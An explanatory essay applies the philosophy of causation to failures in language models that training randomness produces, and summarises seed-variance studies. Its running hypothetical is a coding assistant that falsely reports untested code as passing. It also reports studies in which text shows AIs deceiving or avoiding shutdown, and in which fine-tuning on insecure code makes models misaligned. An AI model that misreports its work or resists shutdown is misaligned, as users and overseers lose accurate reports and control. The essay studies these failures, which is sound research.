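# Type-level and token-level causation in failures of randomly trained models

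## One deployed model and the others its training could have produced

Philosophers distinguish type-level causal claims, such as "Smoking causes lung cancer," from token-level claims, such as "Jill's smoking caused her lung cancer." The first is about smoking and cancer in general, and the second is about one person's illness. Claims about what causes faults in AI systems divide in the same way, because training a neural network involves random choices. Developers who train twice on the same data with the same settings usually get two different models, and sometimes only one of them has a given fault. Someone who blames the fault on a source of training data may mean that training with this source produces models with the fault more often, or that the source caused the fault in this particular model.

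People easily confuse the two claims because the public normally sees only one model from each round of training, and the developers often have no other to compare it with. Knowing how a model is trained helps explain what other models the same training could have produced.

### How a training run proceeds, and where chance enters

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). These probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. The training recipe is everything that developers choose before training starts: the data, the network architecture, the objectives, the settings and the order of the stages. A training run carries out a recipe once and produces one trained model. Training randomness is whatever can differ between runs of the same recipe.

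In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published an unusually complete account of one training recipe, along with the data and checkpoints (states of the model saved partway through training). Their larger model has 32 billion weights. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, it learned to predict about 5.5 trillion tokens of ordinary text, including web pages, academic papers and code.

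Before training on any text, the software draws the model's starting weights at random, for instance from a bell curve centred on zero, as *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) describes. It also shuffles the data and feeds it to the model in small batches. After each batch, it works out which small change to each weight would have improved the predictions, and makes that change. Because each change depends on the weights left by earlier batches, a different order leads to different final weights.

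Computers usually take such random choices from a pseudo-random generator, a procedure that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence with no visible pattern. The same seed always gives the same sequence. In *PolyPythias* (2025), a set of 45 additional pretraining runs of existing small language models, one seed governs both the initial weights and the data order. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) used a separate seed for each of these two sources of randomness. Five runs that differed only in their initial weights, and five that differed only in data order, each spread almost as widely in final prediction error as five that differed in both. Five runs are few for estimating a spread, but the result agrees with earlier work, and the sources of randomness should not be treated as separate contributions that add up. A small difference from any of them seems to be enough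 to give a run a different result.

After pretraining came a shorter stage on selected text, heavy on mathematics and code. Ettinger and colleagues ran this stage twice for the 32-billion-parameter model, with different seeds, and averaged the resulting weights. The 7-billion-parameter version of its predecessor, described in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), is similarly an average of three models that saw the data in different orders. So developers do sometimes save sibling runs, at least for part of training. If the recipe prescribes the repetition and averaging, the whole procedure still counts as one run with one final model.

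Fine-tuning then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers train it further on example answers and, for Olmo 3, on pairs of a better and a worse answer. This training starts from the weights the previous stage produced, so the effects of random choices in pretraining carry over. Fine-tuning adds more randomness through the order of the examples and, in some set-ups, through dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each step.

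In reinforcement learning, the model writes part of its own training material. It produces several answers to a question, the software scores them, and an update makes the answers that scored above the group's average more probable. Ettinger and colleagues sampled these answers at a temperature of 1.0, so they drew each token with the probability the model assigned to it. A lucky, high-scoring answer changes the weights and therefore the next answers, so two runs can drift apart through chance differences in the sampled answers. *Why2Speak* (2026) cautions against judging a reward objective from a single run for this reason; the measured effect changed sign across its own three runs with one objective. Timing can also introduce chance. In the Olmo 3 set-up, many machines wrote answers while others updated the weights, and new weights could arrive in the middle of an answer. The version of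 the model that wrote a given sentence therefore depended on how fast each machine happened to run.

Rounding is a smaller source of randomness, but it is harder to control. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. With three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each sum rounds back down. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives examples of the same effect in number formats that language models use. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which most training runs, do many additions at once, in an order that can vary between executions. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* reports a discrepancy of only 0.003% in one operation, but fixing the random seed does not remove it. Developers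 can only switch off the variation, which reduced the speed of the software library in that test by about 15%.

*Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) separates algorithmic randomness, such as initial weights and batch order, from implementation randomness, which comes from hardware and software. The two interact in reinforcement learning, where one program usually generates the answers and another updates the weights. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) shows that these programs assign noticeably different probabilities to the same answer.

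With enough care, engineers can make a run repeatable. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports two reinforcement learning runs of an 8-billion-weight model with identical training curves, though the method slowed the generation of answers by about a third on average. That result holds for one particular set-up, and the makers of PyTorch, a widely used software library for training, warn in *Reproducibility* (2026) that identical seeds do not guarantee identical results across releases or platforms. A second full-size run also costs about as much as the first. Ettinger and colleagues put the training of their 32-billion-weight model at 56 days on 1,024 GPUs, or about $2.75 million. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) identifies this expense as a constraint on reproducing large language models. So for many deployed models, the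 other runs of the recipe never took place.

### Three things people call a failure

Suppose a coding assistant tells a user that its code has passed all tests, when no tests have been run. People may use the word "failure" for this one output, for the model's tendency to produce such outputs, or for the tendency of the developers' training recipe to produce such models, and chance plays a different role in each.

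For a single output, the weights are fixed and the randomness comes from generating the text. The software draws each token from the model's probabilities, so the same request can produce a false report one time and an honest one the next. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that even when the software always takes the most probable token, rounding can change which of two nearly tied tokens it picks, and the rest of the text may then differ. In a test of 50 trials, engineers at LMSYS gave one model the same prompt while varying how many requests the software processed together. They got three or four different outputs, depending on the software component, and only one after they made the software add numbers in a constant order.

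The model's tendency is a property of its finished weights, and one output is weak evidence of it. Testers need to sample many outputs across many prompts and set a threshold. For example, they might decide that a model has the fault if it reports untested code as tested in more than 5% of a fixed set of tasks. A model over that threshold may still write honest reports most of the time.

The recipe's tendency shows only across runs. Nobody can measure it by testing one model, however thoroughly.

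From here on, "failure" means a trained model's lasting tendency to behave in a specified unwanted way. The failure rate is the share of possible runs of a recipe that end in a model with the failure. A failure rate of 60% means that six in ten runs would end in such a model, not that any one model misbehaves 60% of the time.

These distinctions affect what needs explaining. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) argues that explaining why a model gave a certain output has some use but limited scientific value, and that researchers should instead ask why the model developed the behaviour. That question can still be about one model or about all the models the recipe could produce, as in the earlier example of Jill and her cigarettes.

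### Smoking, and Jill's smoking

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) describes type-level causal claims as relating kinds of event or property, typically without referring to particular individuals, places or times. *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022), in the same encyclopedia, contrasts the type-level claim that drowsy driving causes crashes with the token-level claim that a particular drought caused a particular famine. The type-level claim that smoking causes cancer can be true even though many smokers stay healthy and some non-smokers get cancer. The central idea of the probabilistic view is that smoking makes cancer more likely.

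A type-level claim about training is that a factor changes the failure rate across runs of a recipe, while a token-level claim is that a factor was a cause of the failure in a particular trained model.

A token-level causal claim implies that both the cause and the effect occurred. If Jill's heavy smoking caused her cancer, then she smoked heavily and developed cancer. Likewise, "the source caused this model's failure" is false if the developers never used the source or if the model does not have the failure. The type-level claim does not imply either of these things about any particular model, and it can be true of a recipe that has so far produced only sound models.

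The token-level claim can still be false when both things happened, because Jill may have smoked heavily but got her cancer from asbestos. Philosophers disagree about what else the claim requires, and about how token-level claims relate to type-level ones. Some hold that the two kinds of claim describe different causal relations, others that a type-level claim merely generalises over token-level ones.

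It also matters what takes Jill's place as the individual. *What caused what?* (2017) illustrates the distinction with AlphaGo, the neural network that defeated human champions at Go. A token-level question is which part of the board position caused one particular move, and a type-level question is whether a certain formation by the opponent typically causes AlphaGo to invade. Both questions are about the moves of one trained network. For a model's failure, the individual is the network that one training run produced, and the population consists of the other networks that the same training recipe could have produced.

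Biderman and colleagues point out that researchers who study a behaviour across many seeds treat the details of each seed as noise. That suits a type-level claim, but for a token-level claim those details are part of the history of the model being explained. The ambiguity between the two kinds of claim has already caused trouble in training data attribution, which estimates how a model's behaviour depends on particular training data. Some methods estimate what would happen if one reshuffled the data and retrained, while others hold the actual run fixed and estimate how each example affected that specific model. Biderman and colleagues find that published work commonly confuses these two estimates.

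### A recipe with and without one data source

In a hypothetical case, developers have a training recipe for a coding assistant, and its data includes threads from a programming forum. Some models trained this way tend to report untested code as tested. This failure appears in 60% of the possible runs with the threads, compared with 45% if the threads are removed and nothing else changes. Both figures are exact by stipulation. The developers did one run with the threads, got a model with the failure, and deployed it.

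The type-level claim holds because the forum threads raise the failure rate by 15 percentage points. The token-level claim also meets its minimal condition, since the developers used the threads and the model fails. But a sceptic can reply that nearly half of runs trained without the threads also fail, so this run might have failed either way.

In the contrast case, the failure rate with the threads is still 60%, but without them it is only 15%. Most people would be more willing here to blame the threads for what is wrong with the deployed model. Their reason can't come from the runs with the threads, which fail at the same rate in both cases. The cases differ only in how often runs without the threads would fail, and the developers carried out no such runs.

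Someone who says that the threads caused this model's failure may mean only that the rates differ, 60% against 45%. That is the type-level claim with a particular model attached to it. But they may well mean more, for instance that this model would have come out sound without the threads. In that case the rates are at most evidence for the claim, and we still have to work out how much we can infer from a gap of 15 points, or of 45, about the one model that the developers deployed.

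## Type-level claims as changes in the failure rate

The type-level claim in the forum-thread example rested on two stipulated failure rates, 60% with the threads and 45% without. For real models, researchers have to measure such rates by training and testing, and the rates can differ for reasons unrelated to the suspected source. A definition of the type-level claim has to exclude those reasons.

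### Putting a source in and leaving it out

Take one training recipe and write it in two versions, one with the data source and one without, leaving every other choice alone. The effect of the source is the failure rate of the first version minus that of the second:

effect = P(failure | do(source in)) − P(failure | do(source out))

If the effect is above zero, the type-level claim is true, and the larger the effect, the more the source matters. The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it as the difference between intervening and observing. If we observe that a model's data included the threads, we also learn something about why the developers included them, and about anything else they did for the same reason. An experimenter who adds the threads herself overrides those reasons, so the threads' presence no longer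 gives us information about the rest of the recipe.

This definition suits training better than smoking. Researchers aren't allowed to make people smoke for thirty years, but a developer can delete a folder of training data and train the model again, with cost as the main obstacle.

Leaving out the threads makes the dataset smaller, so the developers must train on less text, repeat some of the rest, or add something new. Hitchcock (1993), in *A Generalized Probabilistic Theory of Causal Relevance*, shows how much the choice of alternative can matter, using a drug trial he takes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. Of the patients on a placebo, 20% recover, against 40% on a moderate dose and 90% on a strong one. Suppose we compare the moderate dose with everything else. If the other patients are split evenly between placebo and strong dose, 55% of them recover, and the moderate dose seems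 to prevent recovery. If there are more than five placebos for every two strong doses, the same dose seems to help, though the drug's chemistry is the same. The result changes because the dose is being compared with a mixture of alternatives, so Hitchcock proposes that causal claims describe how the probability changes from one alternative to another.

The effect of removing forum threads also depends on what replaces them. Textbooks might lower the failure rate, but threads from another forum where people also insist that untested code works might not. A complete type-level claim therefore includes what replaces the source.

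### When two changes ship together

Suppose another company has trained 200 coding assistants over the years, 100 with forum threads in the data and 100 without. The failure appears in 56 of the assistants trained with the threads and 24 of those trained without them. The threads appear to raise the failure rate by 32 percentage points.

But the company also started using machine-written coding dialogues in which the assistant always ends by announcing that the tests passed. It included them in 90 of the 100 runs with threads and only 10 of the 100 runs without. Runs with the dialogues fail 60% of the time and runs without them 20% of the time, whether or not the threads are present, so the threads have no effect on the failure rate. The dialogues account for the whole gap. With the threads, 54 of the 90 runs with dialogues fail and 2 of the other 10, for a total of 56. Without the threads,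 6 of the 10 runs with dialogues fail and 18 of the other 90, for a total of 24.

In the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's term, the dialogues *screen off* the threads from the failure, which means that once we know whether a run used the dialogues, learning about the threads doesn't change the probability that it failed. Reichenbach's 1956 definition of a cause has three conditions: the cause comes before the effect, it raises the effect's probability, and nothing earlier than the cause or simultaneous with it screens it off from the effect. A falling barometer meets the first two conditions for causing a storm but fails the third, because the drop in air pressure screens it off.

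The limit on timing is needed because later events can screen off genuine causes. Suppose threads caused the failure only by teaching the model, halfway through pretraining, to imitate posters who claim that untested code works. Models with that habit would fail equally often whether or not their data had included threads, so the habit would screen off the threads even though the threads were a cause.

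Reichenbach's test worked on the company's records because a few runs had one source without the other. If the company had always introduced both together, no number of old records would have been enough to separate the two sources. Released models usually have this problem because a new version tends to change many things at once. To separate the effects of those changes, someone would have to train a model with only one of them.

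### Training as a draw from a distribution

The discussion so far has treated failure as yes-or-no. Testers usually begin with a score, such as the share of tasks in which a model reports untested code as tested, and a data source can change both the average score and how widely scores spread across training runs. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) set out a framework that covers both effects in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*. They criticize most earlier attribution methods for treating training as a function that turns a dataset into one definite model. In their framework, a training run is a draw from a probability distribution over possible final weights, and the dataset shapes that distribution.

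They start with a dataset D and consider all the models that different initial weights and batches could produce from it. Then they choose a measurement m, which gives a number for any trained model. Since the models vary, the numbers vary too, and m(D) can stand for their distribution. Next they take an example z out of the data and consider the distribution m(D∖z) that retraining would give. The distributional influence of the example is the difference between the two:

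DistInf(z) = Δ( m(D) ‖ m(D∖z) )

Δ can be any rule for comparing two distributions. X is the measurement in a random run with the example, and Y is the same measurement in a random run without it. *Mean influence* is E(X) − E(Y), the difference between the averages. *Variance increase influence* is Var(Y) − Var(X), the increase in variance when the example is removed. *Wasserstein influence* is a distance between the whole distributions. For a single score, one can picture sorting equal numbers of models of each kind from lowest to highest, pairing them in order, and taking the square root of the average squared gap. The same definitions work for a group of examples, such as a whole data source.

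The failure rate is a special case of E(X). Let m be 1 for a model with the failure and 0 for a model without it. Then E(X) is the failure rate with the source, and the mean influence of the forum threads is 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15, which is the effect defined earlier (with deletion as the alternative). The failure rate determines the whole distribution of a yes-or-no measurement, so the other two versions add no information here, though they matter when the measurement is a graded score.

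Mlodozeniec and colleagues demonstrate this on a small artificial curve-fitting task, asking which training point most affected the networks' predictions for one input. Removing point x30 moved the average prediction furthest. Removing x31 moved the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run, and x31 had the greatest Wasserstein influence. Comparing only averages would identify x30 as the most important point and miss x31's effect on the spread.

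The rankings also differ on real data. The researchers retrained small networks on random subsets of two datasets, one on concrete strength and one of handwritten digits, and ranked the subsets by influence. The top tenth by mean influence and the top tenth by Wasserstein influence shared 47% of their members for concrete and 54% for digits. For mean and variance influence, the overlap was 8% and 11%, about what two unrelated rankings would give. These networks are tiny compared with a language model, so the percentages may be different in larger networks, but there is no reason to expect the rankings to coincide there.

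The framework also explains why single examples are so hard to assess. Removing one example from a large dataset shifts the distribution very slightly, and the variation between runs is much larger than that shift. In the concrete task, the predicted shifts closely matched the real ones (a correlation of nearly 0.9) only when the researchers averaged over hundreds of seeds. So a claim that one forum post raised the failure rate will usually be too hard to establish, even if a claim about the whole forum is not.

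### Rare failures

Relying on the average instead of the full distribution is most dangerous when a failure is rare. Suppose that without the threads, every run produces a model that makes false reports in 2% of test tasks. With the threads, 49 runs out of 50 produce a model that does so in 1% of tasks, and the fiftieth produces one that does so in 51%. The average is 2% in both cases, since (49 × 1 + 51) / 50 = 2. The mean influence of the threads on this score is therefore zero, and in a typical run they seem to help.

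However, if a model counts as having the failure above a threshold of 5%, the threads raise the failure rate from 0% to 2%. The Wasserstein influence is 7 percentage points, so it reflects the change. But a distance has no sign, so it would be the same for 7 points of harm as for 7 points of improvement. For a type-level claim about a rare failure, it is better to decide first which models count as failing and then compare the shares of models that fail.

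That takes many training runs. Three runs with the threads would all produce sound models 94% of the time, and a developer would need 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad model.

### Every context, or the average?

Two changes made together can also hide a real effect. Suppose the threads raise the failure rate by 10 percentage points in every recipe, from 10% to 20% where developers fine-tune the model for honesty and from 50% to 60% where they don't. A company worried about the threads uses honesty fine-tuning in 90 of its 100 runs with them, but only 10 of its 100 runs without them. Overall, 24% of the models with threads fail, compared with 46% of the models without. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

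The philosophers Nancy Cartwright and Brian Skyrms pointed out around 1980 that it is a counterexample to Reichenbach's definition, because here a genuine cause goes along with a lower probability of its effect. Cartwright proposed that a cause must raise the probability of its effect in every background context. A background context specifies all the other factors that affect the outcome, except those that the cause itself brings about. Skyrms required only that a cause raise the probability in at least one context and lower it in none.

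John Dupré objected in 1984 with the case of a very rare gene that makes smoking protect its carriers from lung cancer. If people discovered such a gene, they would still say that smoking causes lung cancer. He proposed to weight each context by how common it is and ask whether the cause raises the probability of the effect on average, which is also what a randomised trial measures. Ellery Eells kept the stricter rule but tied causal claims to a population. In his terms, smoking would be a *mixed* cause of lung cancer among people in general, a positive cause among those without the gene and a negative cause among those with it.

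For trained models, whether a source counts as a cause depends heavily on how finely one divides the contexts. If each seed is its own context and settles how the run turns out, the probability of failure in each context is either 0 or 1. Under Cartwright's rule, a source would then count as a cause only if it raised the failure rate from 0% to 100%, which is far too strict. Skyrms's rule would be easier to meet, but a single seed at which the threads happened to prevent the failure would refute the general claim.

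So within one recipe it makes sense to average, as Dupré does, because the procedure that draws the initial weights and shuffles the data determines how often each outcome occurs. No such procedure determines how often each recipe occurs, so "the average effect of forum threads over all recipes" depends entirely on which recipes we count. Here Eells's approach is better, which is to give the effect for a named recipe and to report both effects if the threads do harm under one kind of fine-tuning and good under another. The encyclopedia treats the disagreement between Dupré and Eells as being about how to use the word "cause", since they agree on which factors are relevant. That seems right, so we can use each proposal where it works.

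### Which runs belong in the reference class

Even after naming the training recipe, one has to decide what may differ between runs in order to know which runs to count. In Hitchcock's summary of Eells's theory, every causal claim is relative to a population and to a *type* of population, which one can think of as a set-up that produces populations by chance. The probability of an outcome is how often it would occur in an endless hypothetical series from that set-up. A training recipe is such a set-up in an unusually literal sense.

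On the narrowest reading, only the seed changes between runs. A broader reading also includes differences in hardware-level rounding, and a still broader one includes small changes to the settings. Whether a claim is true can depend on which reading is used. Suppose the forum threads raise the failure rate by 15 percentage points at the developers' exact learning rate (the setting that controls how much each batch changes the weights), but have no effect if that rate is 10% higher or lower. Then the threads raise the failure rate of this exact recipe, but barely raise it across training runs with similar settings. The developers need the first fact to understand their own model. A company considering buying the forum's text needs the second, because it won't use exactly the same settings.

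A failure rate applies to one recipe, which fixes the settings but usually leaves the rounding to chance, so developers can use the rate to answer their question. A claim meant to hold across several settings should list them.

Random selection of data falls in between. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) compares methods of choosing text for pretraining, some of which involve chance. The study trained each model with three seeds but kept its chosen documents fixed, so the reported spread comes only from the initial weights, the data order and dropout. In a separate test of the selection with three more seeds, the study's measure of the chosen text hardly changed. "Retrain on these documents" and "select documents this way and retrain" are different set-ups and could have different failure rates, although the distinction made little difference in that study.

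The class can also be too narrow. If it includes only runs with the same seed on deterministic software, every run is identical, and the failure rate is either 0% or 100%.

### What a probability over seeds is

That last case raises a doubt about the whole approach. If the seed determines the model, the recipe may seem to have no objective probability of failing, and "60%" may seem to reflect only our ignorance of what each seed does.

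Most philosophers who explain causation through probabilities have wanted objective ones. According to the encyclopedia, they usually take these to be frequencies or propensities, where a propensity is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce a certain result. Skyrms instead uses the degrees of belief of a rational agent. Propensities fit badly here because a deterministic program can produce only one result once the seed is set, so any chance would have to come from how the seed was chosen.

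The failure rate is much better understood as a frequency. A seed is often a 32-bit number, which allows 4,294,967,296 possible seeds. If the program turns each seed into a particular model, the share of these models that have the failure is a fact about the program, just as the share of prime numbers below a million is a fact of arithmetic. Nobody could afford to count the failing models, but their number doesn't depend on what anyone knows.

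Seeds that developers pick by hand should serve about as well as random ones, because a good pseudo-random generator turns neighbouring seeds into sequences with no visible relation to each other. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, for example, used the training seeds 42, 1234 and 7777, which a person plainly chose, but the choice of 42 is unlikely to have anything to do with the failure. If developers instead try several seeds and keep the model that looks best, the results influence which seed they keep, and the share of failures among the models they keep can differ from the share among all seeds.

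Probabilistic theories of causation also do not require real chance in the world. Pearl believes that large-scale systems are deterministic, and that probabilities enter because our models omit some causes. For a training run, the omitted causes are the random choices and physical details such as which machine finished first.

When someone applies the rate to one run, the resulting probability does reflect their ignorance about that run. Before testing the model from seed 42, its developers might be 60% confident that it has the failure. After thorough testing, their confidence will be close to 0% or 100%, but the share of failing seeds will still be 60%.

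### A controlled study of text about AI

A few experiments come close to the definition by deliberately changing one pretraining source. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether pretraining on so much text about AI systems behaving badly makes language models behave worse. They pretrained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights, each on about 550 billion tokens. The first used ordinary web text. For the second, they filtered out most text about AI, which removed about 9% of the data, and repeated other documents to replace it. The other two used the ordinary text plus about 1% machine-written documents, such as news articles and science fiction, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI chose the misaligned action, such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown, in the documents for one version, and the aligned action in those for the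 other.

They then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two options and counted how often it picked the misaligned one. The machine-written documents covered situations similar to those in the "article" questions, but not those in the "textbook" questions.

| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
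| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned AI documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned AI documents added | 9% | 6% |

These interventions are well made, and the researchers are explicit about what replaced the text they removed. But they trained only one model per condition. Each run took about 20,000 hours on a high-end GPU, and they say they could not afford more seeds. Their error bars show how much the results vary across eight wordings of the questions, not across training runs. They cite research suggesting that language models train much the same way from seed to seed, which is somewhat reassuring, although *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) mentions a small language model that never learned a particular task in one of five seeds.

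With one run per condition, the strength of the evidence depends on the size of the difference. Suppose, for illustration, that runs of the same recipe vary with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The difference between two runs would then have a standard deviation of about 7 points. The drop from 45% to 9% would be about five times that, so chance would be a poor explanation. The drop from 45% to 31% would be about twice that, which is suggestive, and the rise from 45% to 51% would be less than one standard deviation. So the study gives good evidence that adding aligned documents to this recipe lowers the average score, provided that runs don't vary by tens of points. Tice and colleagues also tried adding the documents only near the end of pretraining and again saw large drops. The main comparison is weak evidence that misaligned documents raise the score, but adding them late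 raised misaligned choices by more, which strengthens the case.

Claims about a failure rate get much less support. Suppose a model counts as failing if it picks the misaligned option in more than 40% of the article questions. The model trained on ordinary text then fails and the one trained with aligned documents does not, but each recipe was run only once. If both recipes failed half the time, this result would still occur one time in four. Any stronger conclusion requires outside knowledge of how much runs vary.

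The effect also depends on what happens after pretraining. When Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same fine-tuning, the one trained on misaligned documents throughout pretraining then made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. They suggest that early exposure may make the bad behaviour easier to train away. But when they added the documents late in pretraining, the increase in misaligned choices could persist after fine-tuning. If these differences are not due to chance, the misaligned documents are a mixed cause in Eells's sense, with the exception arising from the standard last stage of training rather than from a rare gene.

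OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) gives more reason to tie the claim to a recipe. It trained a model about the size of the company's o4-mini reasoning model on part of the same document collection, then used reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding problems. On the original kind of question, the aligned documents still gave the best results and the misaligned ones the worst. In more realistic conversations and tasks, the difference mostly vanished, and on some tests the model trained on the misaligned documents behaved better. This study also had only one run per condition, so some of these reversals may be noise.

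Researchers often use three seeds when training takes fewer resources. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), which studies harmful effects of fine-tuning data, repeats its experiments three times by default and reports the mean. Three runs support a claim about the average better than one run does, and they give a first idea of the spread if the researchers report it. But three runs are too few to estimate a failure rate well. A recipe with a 63% failure rate would still produce three sound models about one time in twenty.

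## How much failures vary between runs of the same recipe

A type-level claim is most informative about a single model when nearly all runs fail with the suspected cause and almost none fail without it. Suppose 98% of runs with the forum threads fail, against 1% of runs without them. Of every 98 failing models trained with the threads, at most one would have failed without them, so developers who have established the type-level claim need hardly any further evidence that the threads caused their own model's failure. With the original rates of 60% and 45%, up to three quarters of the failing models might have failed anyway.

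If runs without the threads never fail, then every failing model trained with them would have been sound without them, even if only 30% of the runs with threads fail. It is harder to tell whether the threads caused a particular model's failure when failure is fairly common with or without them. Researchers can find out whether real failures are like that only by running the same recipe many times.

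### Equal on the standard test, different elsewhere

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and learned from the same examples, and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small added output layer.

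On new sentence pairs from the same collection, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then tested them on pairs that share their words but not their meaning. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor." On pairs like this one, where the subject and object are swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, with an average of 19% and a standard deviation of 17 points. Guessing would score 50%. On passive sentences, no copy scored above 4%. The same recipe can therefore produce one failure in nearly every run and another in only some runs, and a developer with a single copy could not have told which was which.

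The copies also seem to have learned different methods, rather than the same method to different degrees. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes one group that used syntax with some success and another that relied mostly on which words appeared. The two groups' weights lie in separate basins, which are regions where the training error is low, with higher error in between.

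In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data of the kind they trained on. If some of these models behave badly on other kinds of data, nothing in the procedure makes it avoid them.

They contrast this with *structural* failures, where the wrong method does better on the training data than the right one. One skin cancer classifier relied heavily on the ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink really was evidence of cancer in the training images, so any model that classifies those images as well as possible has to use it, and we would expect every run to share the fault.

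To distinguish structural faults from underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues trained models that differed only in an arbitrary choice such as the seed, checked that they did equally well on the standard test, and then gave them stress tests. Some of these tests compared subgroups of the data, some changed the test data systematically, and some altered a detail of one input to see whether the answer changed. A structural fault should lower all the models' scores together, so its failure rate across runs should be near 100%. Underspecification should spread the scores out, and its failure rate can take any value. The researchers found such spreads in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

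### Fifty pretraining runs

The BERT copies shared their pretraining, so they could differ only in what fine-tuning changed. *PolyPythias* repeats the pretraining itself, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Models of the same size reached similar accuracy on multiple-choice questions whatever their seed. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, meaning that their accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Both were 410-million-weight models with sudden jumps in their training error.

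If two out of ten runs of a recipe fail, the usual 95% confidence interval for its failure rate is about 3% to 56%, so ten runs give only a rough estimate of it.

Two runs with nearly the same accuracy can also get different questions wrong. The researchers compared runs' answers using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Between seeds, it was only about 0.5 at the end of training. Runs are therefore almost interchangeable for claims about average accuracy, but not for claims about errors on a particular question.

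An average over many questions can also hide whole skills. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studies Pythia models of the same five sizes, again with ten seeds each. Some skills appeared abruptly and at random during training, when the model learned which earlier words to use for the task.

### Runs that fall into two groups

Ten runs are too few to show the shape of a distribution. In one experiment in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to add, using 200 seeds at each network size. The training problems went up to length 35, and the test problems had length 40.

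At many sizes the results had two peaks. Some runs handled the longer problems, others did badly, and few fell in between. As the networks got larger, the share of runs above 20% accuracy mostly rose gradually. A developer who trained one network of each size could easily have seen a sudden jump from failure to success and concluded that the skill requires a certain size, when the larger size had only made the skill more likely.

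In a second experiment, the researchers trained small language models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit two grammatical rules. The correct rule in English depends on sentence structure, and the other depends on word order. For each mix of training data, they trained models from 80 seeds and tested them on sentences where the rules give different answers. A model scores 100% if it always follows the correct rule and 0% if it always follows the other.

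Some of the remaining training sentences favoured the correct rule. When these made up 10% of the mix, some seeds scored 0% and others 80% to 100%. Adding more made the correct rule more common, but some runs still learned the wrong one even when all the remaining sentences favoured the correct one. The data mix is therefore a type-level cause whose effect on any single run is uncertain. It changed how many runs ended up in the low-scoring and high-scoring groups, but hardly any model scored halfway between them.

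Pretraining a large language model 80 times would cost too much, so for a more realistic test Zhao and colleagues started with finished models from the Qwen2.5 family. They randomly reset the last attention layer and the output layer, then continued training on a mix of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. They repeated this 80 times for each mix. With 5% exam questions, most copies of the half-billion-weight model scored near 0% because they failed to answer in the required format. With 10% exam questions, one group stayed near 0% and another reached at least 25%, the score for guessing. With more than 20% exam questions, all 80 copies scored around the guessing rate or better.

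The same ingredient had almost no effect in small amounts and a reliable effect in large ones. At intermediate amounts, the outcome depended on the seed. The two groups were still visible when a graded measure replaced right-or-wrong scoring. But the distribution of training error across the 80 copies had a single smooth peak, with no obvious sign of the division.

These copies shared nearly all of their starting weights, so independently pretrained models might vary more. Most of the results are also about missing skills. A missing skill can be a failure, but deception and other harmful tendencies may not split into two groups in the same way.

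### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tests 12 open models for it, 11 of them with two fine-tuning seeds. For each seed, it compares a version trained on insecure code with one trained on secure code. The table gives the difference in alignment score for the five models where insecure code did significant harm with at least one seed. Larger numbers mean more harm.

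| Model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 (p < 0.001) | 4.42 (p < 0.001) |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 (p < 0.001) | 1.21 (p < 0.001) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (p = 0.051) | 2.06 (p < 0.001) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (p = 0.205) | 2.29 (p = 0.010) |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (p = 0.192) | 1.00 (p < 0.001) |

The researchers class the last three as inconsistent because, for each, only one of the two seeds gave a p-value below the usual cut-off of 0.05. (The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large.) This inconsistency is a good reason not to judge a model by one fine-tuning run, but it is weaker evidence that the two seeds produced different models. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the p-values imply margins of error wide enough to cover the whole gap between 1.34 and 2.29.

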